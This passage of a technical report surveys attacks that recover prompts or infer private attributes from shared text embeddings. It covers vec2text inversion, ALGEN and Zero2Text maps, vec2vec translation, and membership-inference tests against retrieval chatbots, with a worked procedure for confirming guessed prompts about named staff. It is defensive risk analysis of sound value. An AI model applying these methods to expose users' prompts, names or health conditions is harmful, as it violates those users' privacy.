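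Training inverters for all three encoders took 773 GPU-hours, assuming all five GPUs ran throughout. The inverter for OpenAI's encoder took about 308 of those hours, or two and a half days on the five GPUs. Each encoder needs this training only once, because the same inverter then works on every vector from that encoder. Running the attack on 800 texts took about 55 minutes on one GPU, or four seconds per text. At that rate, a million prompts would take 48 days on one GPU or about five days on ten, which is well within an AI developer's resources.

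#### How much the model guessed

An inverter is a language model, so it can fill gaps with whatever people usually write. If a vector contained little more than the topic of diabetes, the inverter might still produce "What are the symptoms of type 2 diabetes?" because that is a common question. Researchers can measure this effect by shuffling the vectors, so that the inverter gets the embedding of somebody else's prompt, and counting how often its output still matches the original. They can also give it no embedding, much as Li and colleagues did with GPT-2. Elaasar and Lopes ran neither control, and they didn't report the inverter's first guesses separately from the corrected texts.

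Blind guessing can't explain the exact matches, because a model with no information would almost never guess a particular 70-character instruction. But because the controls are missing, we can't tell how much of each recovered prompt came from the vector and how much came from the model. The controls matter even more for the BERTScore results, because two unrelated English questions can also get a high score. Every category except code scored above 87 out of 100, but those scores don't by themselves show near-complete recovery.

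A user whose prompt is partly guessable isn't safer for it, because a partner can confirm a correct guess with a candidate test.

The study also used a single training run per encoder and reports no margins of error. With 800 texts, sampling error alone would move the 24.5% by about three points either way. The gap between health-related and general instructions is much too large to be explained by sampling error, but the small differences between some of the other categories may be due to chance.

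#### Why these rates are probably low

With GTR-base, Elaasar and Lopes recovered at most 15% of the texts in any category, while the earlier studies recovered more than 90% with the same encoder. The studies used different texts, but the earlier attacks also ran for 50 rounds and followed several guesses at once, whereas Elaasar and Lopes stopped after five rounds and followed only one guess. In the reproduction by Seputis and colleagues, the exact-match rate on GTR was 1% after one round, 58% after 20 rounds, and 94% after 50 rounds with several guesses followed at once. Elaasar and Lopes would probably have recovered many more texts exactly with a similar search.

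Elaasar and Lopes's inverters were also trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, while an instruction of 60 to 80 characters is usually under 20 tokens. The ada-002 inverter trained on passages of that length did very badly on 32-token texts, so an inverter trained on short instructions might do much better here. Elaasar and Lopes say their results are not an upper bound. For a feed of short prompts embedded with text-embedding-3-small, 24.5% is best read as what a modest attack achieves.

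### Length, phrasing and unfamiliar text

Longer texts are harder to recover exactly, partly because every token must be right. If an attack gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it recovers a whole text of n tokens with probability pⁿ. Morris and colleagues reported an exact recovery rate of 60.9% for ada-002 embeddings of texts about 32 tokens long, which corresponds to a p of about 0.985. The same p would give a rate of about 28% at 81 tokens.

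They actually got 8.0%, so the accuracy for each token must have fallen too. One likely reason is that a fixed-size vector has to hold more details as the text grows, and the encoder drops some of them. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) gives this explanation for its own results with a different kind of attack. As the texts grew from 16 to 128 tokens, the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed embeddings fell from 0.81 to 0.73, but the word overlap hardly changed, with an F1 score of about 50 at every length. A long prompt is therefore harder to recover word for word, but an attacker may still recover many of its words.

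The results for vec2text stop at 128 tokens, and many real prompts, which may contain whole emails or contracts, are much longer. The exact-match rates for short questions may not apply to these longer prompts, but a sender can't assume that a long prompt reveals nothing. A system that splits long prompts into chunks and embeds each one would lose any protection that length gives.

Familiar phrasing makes recovery easier. The inverter has learned which sentences are common, so it needs the vector only for the choices that remain. After "What are the symptoms of", for instance, it mainly has to identify the illness. This may be why the health-related instructions had the highest rates with all three encoders. The paraphrase results are consistent with this. When Elaasar and Lopes asked for the same meaning in clearly different words, the exact-match rate for OpenAI's encoder fell from 24.5%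 to 19.8%. But rewriting can also change the number of tokens and the style, so the comparison doesn't prove that unusual phrasing caused the drop.

The inverter does worse on unfamiliar text because it tends to replace rare words with common ones. Morris and colleagues found that it recovered words more reliably the more often they had appeared in training. It still recovered some words that had never appeared, because it builds them from smaller pieces that had. They also found that it often got brackets and dashes wrong, even though these were common in the training data. That may help explain the low scores for code, where one wrong bracket makes the whole snippet a failure.

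Surnames, project names and account numbers are often rare, so an inverter is more likely to garble them than the words around them. This gives the most sensitive parts of a prompt only weak protection, since the inverter still recovered 89% of the full names in the short clinical notes and more than a third of the easy passwords.

### When an inverter fails

If a company downloads vec2text, runs it on a sample of its own embeddings and gets nonsense, the vectors may still be unsafe to share. Two studies tested inverters on ada-002 embeddings of passages of the same length from the same collection. One inverter recovered 60.9% of the passages and the other 4.8%, so a company that tested only the second would have underestimated the leak more than twelvefold.

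Retraining on the right kind of text can also improve an inverter that appears to fail. In the deleted-vector experiments described earlier, the standard inverter recovered almost nothing of the intensive-care notes until the researchers retrained it on medical text. *ctELM* (Ondov, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives another example with much longer texts, summaries of clinical trials that average 304 tokens, far beyond the limit of the published vec2text models. The published vec2text model reached a cosine similarity of 0.70, and the same model retrained on longer summaries reached 0.77. The paper's own inverter, built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, reached 0.87.

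The comparison isn't exact, because the Llama inverter worked on vectors from a different encoder. A similarity of 0.87 also doesn't mean that it recovered the original words, since the reconstruction with the wrong birthday scored 0.99. Ondov and colleagues were not testing a privacy attack, and they did not report how many drug names or patient numbers their inverter got right. Still, their results suggest that vec2text fails on long texts partly because of its own limits, not only because of limits in the vectors.

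An attacker can also train an inverter against a particular protection. If a sender adds random noise to its vectors, an inverter trained on clean vectors does worse, but *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes one trained on noisy vectors from the start. A sender who tests the noise only against the standard inverter would not learn how well it protects against one trained this way.

Another AI developer would be especially well placed to build a strong inverter. Its logs contain many real prompts similar in length and style to those behind the shared vectors, and it already has the encoder to embed them. None of the published studies trained an inverter on such logs. Song and Raghunathan found that training on text similar to the target text gave a small advantage, even with a quarter as many sentences. Later results on text length suggest that the advantage could be much larger for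 exact recovery.

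## Recovering text with little or no training data

Training vec2text takes millions of text-embedding pairs, which someone who steals a database usually can't make without the encoder. Since 2024, researchers have found ways to avoid needing the pairs, the training and finally the encoder. These attacks mostly recover what a text is about and only some of its wording.

Many of the studies report ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, on a scale of 0 to 100. A score near 10 is almost no evidence that an attack recovered the text, because the attack in *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) scored 7 on one collection of texts and 12 on another even when it was given random vectors.

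### Building a substitute encoder

Suppose a company accidentally publishes a log of 8,000 prompts with their vectors. A thief has a million more vectors from the same encoder, but not their text, and can't run the encoder because it is private. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack designed for this situation.

The attacker takes any free encoder and adds an adapter, a small trainable layer that converts its vectors into imitations of the private encoder's. Training adjusts the adapter until the converted vector of each leaked text is close to the private encoder's vector for that text. It also makes the converted vectors of any two leaked texts about as similar to each other as their private vectors are. The attacker can then run public texts through this substitute encoder to make as many artificial pairs of text and vector as they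 like, and train an inverter on them.

An inverter trained on imitations may fail on real vectors. Huang and colleagues therefore also train a discriminator, a model trained to distinguish imitations from real vectors, and adjust the substitute so that the discriminator classifies its imitations as real.

With 8,000 leaked pairs and vectors from OpenAI's ada-002, the attack scored 22 on sentences from Wikipedia, 20 on film reviews and 13 on news. An inverter trained on the leaked pairs alone scored 14, 11 and 6. With only 500 leaked pairs and a different encoder, the substitute raised the Wikipedia score from 6 to 14. Huang and colleagues attribute the low news scores to the length of the texts, which average 28 words, compared with 18 and 21 for the other two sets.

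The attack did far better on the opening sentences of intensive-care notes. With 4,000 leaked pairs, it recovered 99% of the patients' ages and 79% of their diseases. In one note it replaced "history of cardiomyopathy" with "past of cardiomyopathy" and got everything else right. The other two reconstructions printed in the paper also match the originals except for a couple of swapped synonyms.

The scores of 13 to 22 are a better guide to how the attack would do on unfamiliar prompts. Huang and colleagues enlarged their leaked set with copies that a language model had reworded, apparently two words at a time. If some test notes closely resembled leaked ones, the inverter could have learned them during training. Clinical notes also follow set formulas, which may make them easier to recover.

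### Fitting a map between two encoders

ALGEN needs fewer leaked pairs because it doesn't train anything on them. The attacker first trains an inverter for their own encoder on 150,000 public texts, which took Chen and colleagues three hours on one GPU. The attacker then only has to convert the victim's vectors into the ones their own encoder would have produced.

ALGEN does this with a matrix W, a grid of numbers that multiplies one vector to give another. If vᵢ is the victim's vector for leaked text i and aᵢ is the attacker's own vector for the same text, the best W is the one that makes the total squared error as small as possible:

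minimise Σ |aᵢ − vᵢW|², which gives W = (VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀA

V holds the victim's vectors, one per row, A holds the attacker's vectors in the same order, and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. This is ordinary least squares, which statisticians use to fit a line through points.

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers and the attacker has three leaked texts:

| Leaked text | Victim's vector | Attacker's vector |
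|---|---|---|
| "How to pick a lock" | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| "How to bake a cake" | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| "How to bake a cake shaped like a lock" | (1, 1) | (1.3, 2) |

- VᵀV has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse has the rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3).
- VᵀA has the rows (1.3, 4) and (2.3, 2).
- Multiplying the inverse by VᵀA gives W the rows (0.1, 2) and (1.1, 0).

No matrix fits all three texts perfectly, and this one is off by 0.1 for each. If the attacker intercepts the vector (2, 1) without its text, they convert it to 2 × (0.1, 2) + 1 × (1.1, 0) = (1.3, 4). Their inverter then turns (1.3, 4) into words.

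Chen and colleagues report that a single leaked pair is enough for a partly successful attack, with a score of about 10. The mathematics doesn't support this. With only the lock text, the fitted W has the rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), so it turns the cake vector into (0, 0) and the intercepted vector into (0, 4). Every result lies on the line through the lock text's own vector. All that the inverter can learn about any other text is one number, its similarity to the leaked one. (With fewer pairs than a vector has numbers, VᵀV has no inverse, and the attacker uses a standard replacement called the pseudoinverse.)

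The score rose with more pairs, passing 20 with 30 pairs and reaching 41 with 1,000, both for ada-002 and for OpenAI's newer text-embedding-3-large. Vec2text stayed below 20 when Chen and colleagues trained it on the same 1,000 pairs. The inverter scored only 54 even with vectors from the attacker's own encoder, which need no conversion, so at 1,000 pairs the inverter probably limits the attack more than the map does.

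The scores depend heavily on the texts. On MS MARCO passages, ALGEN scored 24 against ada-002 when its inverter was trained on the same collection, and 19 when it was trained on other web text. When *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) fitted the map on 1,000 web texts unrelated to its test passages, ALGEN scored about 14. On the web texts where it did best, ALGEN's F1 score for names, dates and similar details from ada-002 vectors was only 22, with a higher score for organisations (34) than for dates (14).

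Some recovered texts score low even though they capture the meaning accurately. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the original was a French phrase for an organic compound containing only carbon, and the attack produced "a chemical compound composed of carbon". The two share hardly any words, so the ROUGE-L score is close to zero.

ALGEN needs leaked texts as well as their embeddings, because each row of A comes from the same text as the matching row of V. An attacker who has those pairs can run ALGEN without querying the encoder. Both ALGEN and the substitute encoder can therefore work from a leaked log of texts and embeddings alone. Raelijohn and colleagues instead list ALGEN as needing access to the encoder and say that it needs only leaked embeddings.

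### Searching with a language model

An attacker who can run the encoder doesn't need leaked pairs or an inverter trained for that encoder. ZSinvert, the 2025 attack that recovered about half of the words at every length tested, gives a language model an open-ended prompt and has it propose ways to continue. The attacker embeds these candidates, keeps the ones closest to the target vector, and has the language model continue those. This produces a rough text, which a correction model rewrites several times while the attacker again keeps the closest versions.

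Vec2text's corrector works with only one encoder because it takes embeddings as input. ZSinvert's correction model works on text, so its developers could train it once and use it with any encoder.

ZSinvert's best-known result is a leakage rate above 80% on the publicly released emails of Enron, the collapsed energy company. A language model compared each original email with its reconstruction and answered yes or no to whether the reconstruction leaked any information about the original. A reconstruction that revealed only that an email concerned an expense report could count as a leak. The rate therefore measures the share of emails that leaked something, not how much of each email the attack recovered.

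#### Zero2Text

Zero2Text, by Kim and colleagues, also searches with a language model, but it reduces the number of queries by predicting the encoder's answers. It builds a text one token at a time:

1. A small language model proposes up to 1,000 ways to continue the text.
2. A free encoder on the attacker's machine embeds all of them, and a matrix converts these vectors into estimates of what the real encoder would produce.
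3. The attacker sends only the most promising candidates to the real encoder.
4. The attacker uses the true vectors that come back to refit the matrix, then scores all the candidates again.
5. The attacker keeps the ten best texts, judged by how natural they are and how close they come to the target, and returns to step 1.

The refitting in step 4 uses ridge regression, a variant of least squares:

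W = (EᵀE + λI)⁻¹EᵀẼ

E holds the local vectors of every candidate sent so far, and Ẽ holds the real encoder's vectors for the same candidates. I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Kim and colleagues set λ to 0.1.

The added term keeps the calculation stable when there are few pairs. With a single local vector (1, 0), the matrix EᵀE has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so it has no inverse. Adding 0.1 along the diagonal changes the rows to (1.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), and the matrix can then be inverted. The method is "online" because the attacker refits W as new vectors arrive.

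ALGEN fits one map for all texts, whereas Zero2Text fits a new one for each target text. Zero2Text fits the map to pairs made from its guesses at the target, so the map needs to be accurate only near the target. Kim and colleagues checked the map's accuracy by using it to convert the vectors of the true texts. On biomedical passages embedded with text-embedding-3-small, Zero2Text's converted vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.61 to the real ones, compared with 0.32 for ALGEN's.

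With the same encoder, Zero2Text scored 26 on both MS MARCO and the biomedical passages. Its MS MARCO score rose to 29 when Kim and colleagues switched to a different local encoder. They tested 200 texts from each collection and limited the output to 32 tokens. One original text described BACnet, a protocol for controlling heating and other building systems. The reconstruction used different words but still named BACnet and its use in building automation. It also added an invented claim that BACnet was the most widely used such protocol.

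Kim and colleagues also report that Zero2Text beats vec2text by a wide margin. But they trained vec2text on only 1,000 unrelated web texts, and it is normally trained on millions. The comparison is relevant to an attacker limited to a few thousand queries, but not to a partner who can run the encoder freely.

Zero2Text sent the encoder an average of 2,180 texts for each one it recovered. At that rate, recovering a million prompts would take about 2.2 billion queries, which a company selling access to the encoder would probably notice. A partner with its own copy would only have to pay for the computing. The attack can't work without the encoder. Kim and colleagues also restricted the output to ASCII characters, so their version can't reproduce a prompt in Chinese or Arabic.

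### Translating vectors from an unknown encoder

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a thief who has only vectors, and doesn't know which encoder made them, can still recover some of their content. Its method, vec2vec, translates vectors from an unknown encoder into the space of a known one without any matching pairs of vectors from the two encoders.

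The method relies on different encoders arranging texts in similar ways. Two encoders may give a prompt about locks completely different numbers, but both place it nearer to texts about burglary than to texts about baking. Jha and colleagues conjecture that such encoders share an underlying structure that a model can learn.

The attacker embeds other texts in the same language with the known encoder, then trains a network on those vectors and the stolen ones. For each encoder, the network has an input adapter that converts that encoder's vectors into a shared latent space and an output adapter that converts them back. To translate a stolen vector, the attacker passes it through the unknown encoder's input adapter and then the known encoder's output adapter.

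With no correct translations to learn from, the network trains on four other requirements:

- **Adversarial losses:** discriminators try to tell translated vectors from real ones, and to tell which encoder a latent vector came from. The network learns to fool them.
- **Reconstruction:** a vector that enters the latent space and returns to its own encoder's space should come back unchanged.
- **Cycle consistency:** a vector translated to the other encoder's space and back should also come back unchanged. The penalty is |F₂(F₁(x)) − x|², where F₁ translates in one direction and F₂ in the other.
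- **Preserved similarities:** two texts that were close before translation should still be close afterwards.

The adversarial losses alone would allow a translator to turn a lock prompt's vector into a realistic vector for a cake recipe. Cycle consistency would still allow this if the return translation turned the cake vector back into the lock vector. Preserving similarities makes such swaps much harder, because the translated lock prompt would be close to text about frosting, which it wasn't close to before translation. When Jha and colleagues removed either the cycle loss or the similarity loss, the translator almost never found the right match.

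With all the losses in place, they translated vectors of short passages and found the nearest of 8,192 true vectors to each translation. The nearest vector belonged to the right text 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of encoders. But the average cosine similarity between translated and true vectors was only 0.74 to 0.92, which is too low for an attacker to expect to recover the exact wording.

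#### What the translations gave away

Jha and colleagues ran ZSinvert on the translated vectors of 50 Enron emails and asked the judge the same yes-or-no question about leakage. With the best pair of encoders, it answered yes for 80% of the emails. An email to John about "Trades for 3/1/02" was reconstructed as "future transactions may await John G". Jha and colleagues report no control in which the judge compared each email with a reconstruction of a different one, so some of the yes answers may reflect features that most office emails share.

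They also tried to infer attributes by comparing each translated vector with the embeddings of possible labels. For tweets, the top guess among 19 topics was right 24% to 38% of the time, about as often as with the known encoder's own vectors. For medical records, they counted a success if any of ten guesses from 2,673 disease descriptions was right. Between unrelated encoders, translated vectors succeeded for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 3% to 20% for untranslated vectors. Between related encoders, translated vectors succeeded for up to 90% of records, but untranslated vectors did better in all six of those pairings.

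#### How many vectors it takes

Most of the experiments used a million vectors from each encoder. To see how many stolen vectors an attacker needs, Jha and colleagues reduced the number from one encoder and kept a million from the other, whose vectors the attacker can make. The translator found the right match 81% of the time with 50,000 stolen vectors, but only 1% with 10,000.

Training usually took one to seven days on a GPU and often failed. Between two unrelated encoders, only 3 of 15 training runs reached 80% accuracy within the time allowed. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. A thief without true pairs can't measure accuracy and would have to choose a run by some other measure, such as the cycle error.

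The translator also did worse on unfamiliar subjects. After training on questions and Wikipedia passages, it transferred well to tweets, but with medical records and unrelated encoders, it found the right match only 1% to 60% of the time.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced the network with a single matrix. The method uses k-means to sort each encoder's vectors into 20 groups. If one encoder has a group that is close to a second group and far from a third, the other encoder should have three groups in the same arrangement. The method searches for the pairing of groups that makes the two encoders' arrangements agree best, and repeats this 30 times to reduce the effect of bad pairings.

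The program then uses the paired groups as landmarks and describes every vector by its similarity to each one. It uses these descriptions to match each vector with the average of its 50 nearest neighbours from the other encoder, then fits a rotation to these approximate pairs. It applies the rotation, finds better matches and fits the rotation again.

This took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, with about 26,000 vectors from each encoder. It found the right match among 8,192 at least 96% of the time for every pair of encoders. Dar didn't try to recover any text from the translated vectors. The two sets of vectors came from random halves of one collection, so their topics matched closely. An attacker would have to guess the mix of topics in a monitoring feed, so the groups might not line up as well.

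### Gist and wording

The studies used different texts and scores, so the results below don't rank the attacks.

| Attack | Data needed | Queries to the victim's encoder | Text length | Best measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute encoder | 8,000 leaked pairs in the main tests | None | 18 to 28 words on average | ROUGE-L of 22 on general text |
| ALGEN | 1,000 pairs | None if the pairs are leaked | Short web texts | ROUGE-L of 46 |
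| ZSinvert | The target vector | Many for each text | 16 to 128 tokens | Token F1 of about 50, some leakage from over 80% of emails |
| Zero2Text | The target vector | About 2,180 for each text | Up to 32 tokens | ROUGE-L of 29 |
| vec2vec | About 50,000 vectors or more | None | Trained on 64-token passages | Some leakage from 80% of 50 emails |
| mini-vec2vec | About 26,000 vectors | None | Questions and Wikipedia passages | Right match at least 96% of the time, no text recovery tested |

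Vec2text recovered most short passages word for word, and none of these results comes close to that. A partner that wants exact prompts would still train an inverter. But it could first search a small sample, which takes little compute, to find out whether the feed contains anything that justifies training one. The gist alone can also do harm, as in the Helen Marsh example.

The translation attacks matter most when the attacker is a database host or a thief who lacks the encoder. Such attackers could previously do little more than group similar prompts. With tens of thousands of vectors from one encoder, they may now be able to learn what many of the prompts were about, so keeping the encoder's name secret is a weak safeguard for a large feed. A small feed is better protected against the translators tested so far, unless the host also stores other customers' vectors from the same encoder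 and can pool them.

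## Inferring attributes and testing for known texts

A receiver can learn something harmful from a vector without recovering the prompt's wording. For example, the inverter that Elaasar and Lopes trained reconstructed a question about type 2 diabetes incorrectly but still named the illness. They warn that their reconstruction rates don't show how often an attack would recover sensitive attributes, which takes a different experiment to measure.

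### Predicting attributes from labelled vectors

To infer an attribute, an attacker starts with texts whose attribute is already known. Suppose a receiver wants to find prompts from people with depression. It could collect a few thousand public posts, half of them from a support forum for depression, and run them through the feed's encoder. It would then train a small classifier to separate the two groups of vectors and apply it to the feed. A linear classifier is often enough. It multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the results, and flags the prompt if the total passes a threshold.

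Song and Raghunathan tested this procedure on authorship. They took sentences by 100 to 800 authors from a large collection of books and gave the classifier between 10 and 50 labelled sentences from each author. For each new sentence, they checked whether the right author was among the classifier's top five predictions. With the best encoders, the classifier was 1.5 to 3 times as accurate as earlier methods.

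Those encoders had learned to give neighbouring sentences similar vectors. Neighbouring sentences in a book usually share an author, so the training also brought each author's sentences closer together as a side effect. The labelled and test sentences came from the same authors' books, so recurring characters and settings may have helped identify the author as much as writing style did.

The evidence on race is more recent and shows a weaker effect. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that asked a language model to summarise hospital notes. They trained classifiers on vectors from 20,000 prompts to predict which of five racial groups the hospital had recorded for the patient. The prompts left out the race field, and each group appeared equally often, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifiers were right about 32% of the time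 on vectors that average the model's numbers over all the tokens, as many encoders do.

A receiver couldn't rely on that for any one patient. But a classifier that read clinicians' own summaries of hospital stays scored only 30%, so the vectors may have revealed about as much as ordinary text would. Liu and colleagues also describe the averaged vectors as highly predictive of recorded gender.

They then trained the model to hide race in a different vector, the one for the prompt's last token. The classifiers' score fell to 20.3% on that vector, which is no better than chance, but was still about 32% on the averaged vector from the same model. A sender therefore has to test the exact vector it shares.

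Accuracy alone can mislead. If 90% of the people behind a feed are native English speakers, a receiver who always answers "native" is right 90% of the time without looking at a vector, so a classifier with 91% accuracy would add almost nothing. For this reason, *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) argues that a test should measure how much better a receiver can infer an attribute with the protected data than from population figures alone.

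These attacks are hard to separate from monitoring because a misuse classifier works in the same way. A receiver could use the vectors meant for NVIDIA's jailbreak detector to train a classifier for pregnancy, religion or union membership, if it could find or write enough labelled examples. Some monitoring also depends on sensitive information, since a vector that lets a team detect prompts about self-harm has to contain information about the user's mental health. A developer can train an encoder to hide attributes it names in advance, but the receiver can later test for attributes the developer didn't name.

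### Three questions called membership inference

Researchers use "membership inference" to mean testing whether a text belongs to one of three sets: the texts used to train an encoder, the records in a searchable database, or the prompts encoded in a set of shared vectors. Results for one set are weak evidence about the others.

Song and Raghunathan tested whether texts had been used in training by checking if adjacent sentences from a training book had more similar vectors than adjacent sentences from other books. They report the attacker's advantage, which is the share of training texts the attack flags minus the share of other texts it flags. The advantage stayed below 0.1 for pairs of sentences but reached 0.3 for whole books with unusual vocabulary. An attack could achieve 0.3 by flagging half of the training books and a fifth of the others.

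*Membership Inference on Word Embedding and Beyond* (Mahloujifar, Inan and colleagues, 2021) reports a stronger result with Word2Vec, an older model that stores one fixed vector for each word. The attack looks for pairs of words that appear together in one person's emails but rarely elsewhere. If the model places those words unusually close together, it probably trained on the emails. The attack was correct about 90% of the time on users simulated with Enron emails, compared with 50% for guessing.

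Newer studies cover encoders that handle images. *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* (2026) tests whether a person's identifying details were in the training data, and *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks* (2025) links better encoders to a greater risk of membership inference attacks.

All of these attacks expose people whose texts trained the encoder. They matter for a monitoring feed if the company trained or adapted the encoder on its own users' prompts. If the encoder was trained only on public web pages, the attacks reveal nothing about which prompts are in the feed.

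Many chatbots search a private collection of documents before they answer, and an outsider may want to know whether a certain document is in it. Naseh, Peng and Suri (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested for this by asking such systems 30 ordinary questions that they could answer only with the target document. The attack cost less than two cents per document and, with false alarms held to 1%, detected about twice as many of the stored documents as earlier attacks did.

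*Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) cuts the number of questions to five. A system that has the document tends to answer with its precise facts, while a system without it has to invent an answer or decline. *DCMI* (2025) explains that near-copies in the collection can spoil the test because the system may retrieve a similar document instead.

A monitoring team would face this attack if it let outsiders question a chatbot that looks up past prompts, but it could defend itself by watching the questions. *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker's question is typically very similar to only one stored document, and uses this to detect the attack and hide the document. A partner that already holds the vectors has an easier method, which the sender can't watch.

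### Testing a guess against the feed

The partner can test a guess at a prompt by running it through the same encoder and comparing the result with the shared vectors. If the guess is right, its vector will be almost the same as the original prompt's.

Suppose a company uses a chatbot to write staff letters, and the receiver knows a common prompt from an online guide: "Draft a final written warning for [name] about unexplained absences." The receiver also has a staff list with 1,000 names. The test takes four steps:

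1. Put each name into the template, which gives 1,000 candidate texts.
2. Embed them with the feed's encoder.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between each candidate and each shared vector.
4. Accept a match only if the similarity is extremely close to 1.

For one shared vector, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Candidate | Similarity to the shared vector |
|---|---|
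| Daniel Okafor | 0.999999 |
| Danielle Okafor | 0.981 |
| Daniel Okoro | 0.968 |
| The other 997 names | 0.70 to 0.95 |

The receiver now knows that somebody asked for a warning letter to Daniel Okafor, but it doesn't know who unless the vector comes with a user code. Testing all 1,000 candidates against a feed of a million vectors takes a billion comparisons, which a graphics processor can do in seconds.

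Names strongly affect the embeddings that real encoders produce. In *What is in a name?*, Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) took short summaries of films and books and made 20 versions of each with different names. When they changed only the names of people in the book summaries, the average similarity between versions was 0.75 with the free encoder MiniLM and 0.91 with Google's Gemini encoder. When they also changed the names of countries, it was 0.74 to 0.80 with two of OpenAI's encoders. These averages are well below 1, the score for identical texts, but they don't show how similar the closest pairs were, and a one-line prompt with a single name may behave differently.

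#### How close a match has to be

The receiver can't always demand a similarity of exactly 1, because the number format and the hardware can both change a text's embedding. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) embedded the same texts five times under each of eight configurations and got identical vectors every time, but changing the number format changed the vectors. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), switching to another model of graphics processor changed every set of embeddings. Eleven days later, a second machine with that same model reproduced the new results exactly. *Valori* (2025) found differences in the stored bits of vectors that the same code produced on a Windows PC and a MacBook.

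A small tolerance covers such differences, and the receiver can choose it by comparing the candidates' vectors with each other. If the two closest names have vectors with a similarity of 0.98, a threshold of 0.9999 separates every name on the list and still allows for rounding errors.

A correct match could still mislead if two different texts had the same vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that this almost never happens in GPT-type models, which read text from left to right. With probability one, different prompts give different vectors at the last token, and the team found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models. The proof doesn't cover encoders that average over all tokens, and they say quantisation is one way to create identical vectors. For averaging encoders, the evidence is that Morris has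 never seen two texts share an embedding.

#### When near-duplicates cause false matches

Long templates are riskier than short ones. If an encoder averaged fixed token vectors, changing one token in a ten-token text would move the average by a tenth of the difference between the old and new token vectors, but in a thousand-token text it would move the average by only a thousandth of that difference. This is a rough guide because tokens affect each other in real encoders, but two copies of a long contract that differ in one digit of an account number could fall within the tolerance.

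Some differences between texts don't change the vector. Many encoders cut off text beyond a maximum length, and some ignore capital letters. If the sender replaces names with placeholders before embedding, as in the Microsoft design, all 1,000 candidates produce the same vector, so the test can confirm only the template. The test also couldn't distinguish between two employees called Daniel Okafor.

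False matches become much more common when the receiver doesn't know the exact wording and has to lower the threshold. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) measured this on a semantic cache, which stores the embeddings of earlier prompts and their answers. If a new prompt is similar enough to a stored one, the system returns the stored answer within milliseconds. An attacker can send a guess and time the reply to learn whether another user asked something similar.

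The researchers guessed at requests for a meeting agenda about a named patient with a certain illness, while the simulated user worded the request freely. They ran 500 tests of each kind:

| What the user had asked about | Match with one guess | Match with five differently worded guesses |
|---|---|---|
| The guessed name and illness | 81.4% | 95.4% |
| The same name, another illness | 11.6% | 15.2% |
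| The same illness, another name | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| Something unrelated | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The attack confused illnesses about twice as often as names. This fits an example from Manchanda and Shivaswamy, in which most of the encoders they tried produced more similar embeddings for two opposite stories about a man called Alejandro than for the same story told once about Alejandro and once about Jelani. A receiver with a loose threshold may therefore attach the wrong illness to the right person.

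The last row of the table matters most for a large feed. If ten of 100,000 prompts were about the guessed patient and illness and the rest were unrelated, the five guesses would find nine or ten of them, along with about 500 false matches. A threshold near 1 would avoid nearly all the false matches but find only prompts the receiver had guessed word for word. A partner holding the vectors can use both thresholds, whereas the attacker in the cache experiment learned only whether the similarity had passed a fixed limit.

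### Which prompts a receiver can guess

The candidate test works best on prompts that many people phrase alike. *InputSnatch* (2024) cites research finding that up to 31% of calls to language models are redundant, meaning that a cache could answer them with responses to earlier calls. Not all of these calls repeat an earlier prompt word for word, but a good share of traffic still seems predictable.

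*Mirage* (2026), a design for protecting another kind of cache, gives a limit that applies to any attack of this kind in which each guess is simply right or wrong:

P(success) ≤ K × p

K is the number of guesses, and p is the probability of the single most likely text. If all the possible texts are equally likely, a million guesses give these results:

| What the receiver doesn't know | Possible texts | Highest chance of success |
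|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 names | 1,000 | 100% |
| The name and one of 200 illnesses | 200,000 | 100% |
| The name, the illness and a date of birth within 80 years | 5.8 billion | 0.02% |
| A random password of 12 letters and digits | 3 × 10²¹ | Practically zero |

Free writing soon becomes impossible to guess. If each of 40 words could plausibly be any of ten, there are 10⁴⁰ versions.

Being long does not protect a text that the receiver already has. An employer that wants to know whether someone pasted a certain 300-word memo into a chatbot needs to test only a few guesses, such as the memo by itself and the memo after "Summarise this:". A longer document could also be at risk if the system splits prompts into chunks, because the receiver can embed chunks of its own copy.

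A receiver can also see how close each wrong guess came, which makes the limit less reassuring than the table suggests. *Mirage* describes the same weakness in its setting, where the speed of a reply can show how much of a guess was right. If the similarity rose reliably with each correct detail, the receiver could find the name first, then the illness, then the date of birth, using about 30,000 guesses instead of 5.8 billion.

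A receiver could also use an inverter to recover most of a sentence, then correct a wrong name by testing each name on a staff list.

*Mirage* protects its cache by counting each user's different guesses and slowing the replies once there are too many. A sender can't do this with a monitoring feed, because the receiver makes its guesses on its own computers. Hiding the encoder's name is also weak protection, given the attack Raelijohn and colleagues demonstrated.

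Longer vectors don't prevent the test either, because it depends only on the same text producing the same vector. The extra numbers also give two similar prompts more ways to differ. A better encoder tends to capture more of the differences between texts, which reduces false matches. Even if an encoder's vectors changed little when a name changed, the correct guess would still have a similarity of 1, and the receiver would only need a stricter threshold. Storing fewer bits for each number can give different texts the same code, but the receiver can shorten its candidates' vectors in the same way and compare the codes.

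## Measuring what a monitoring feed gives away

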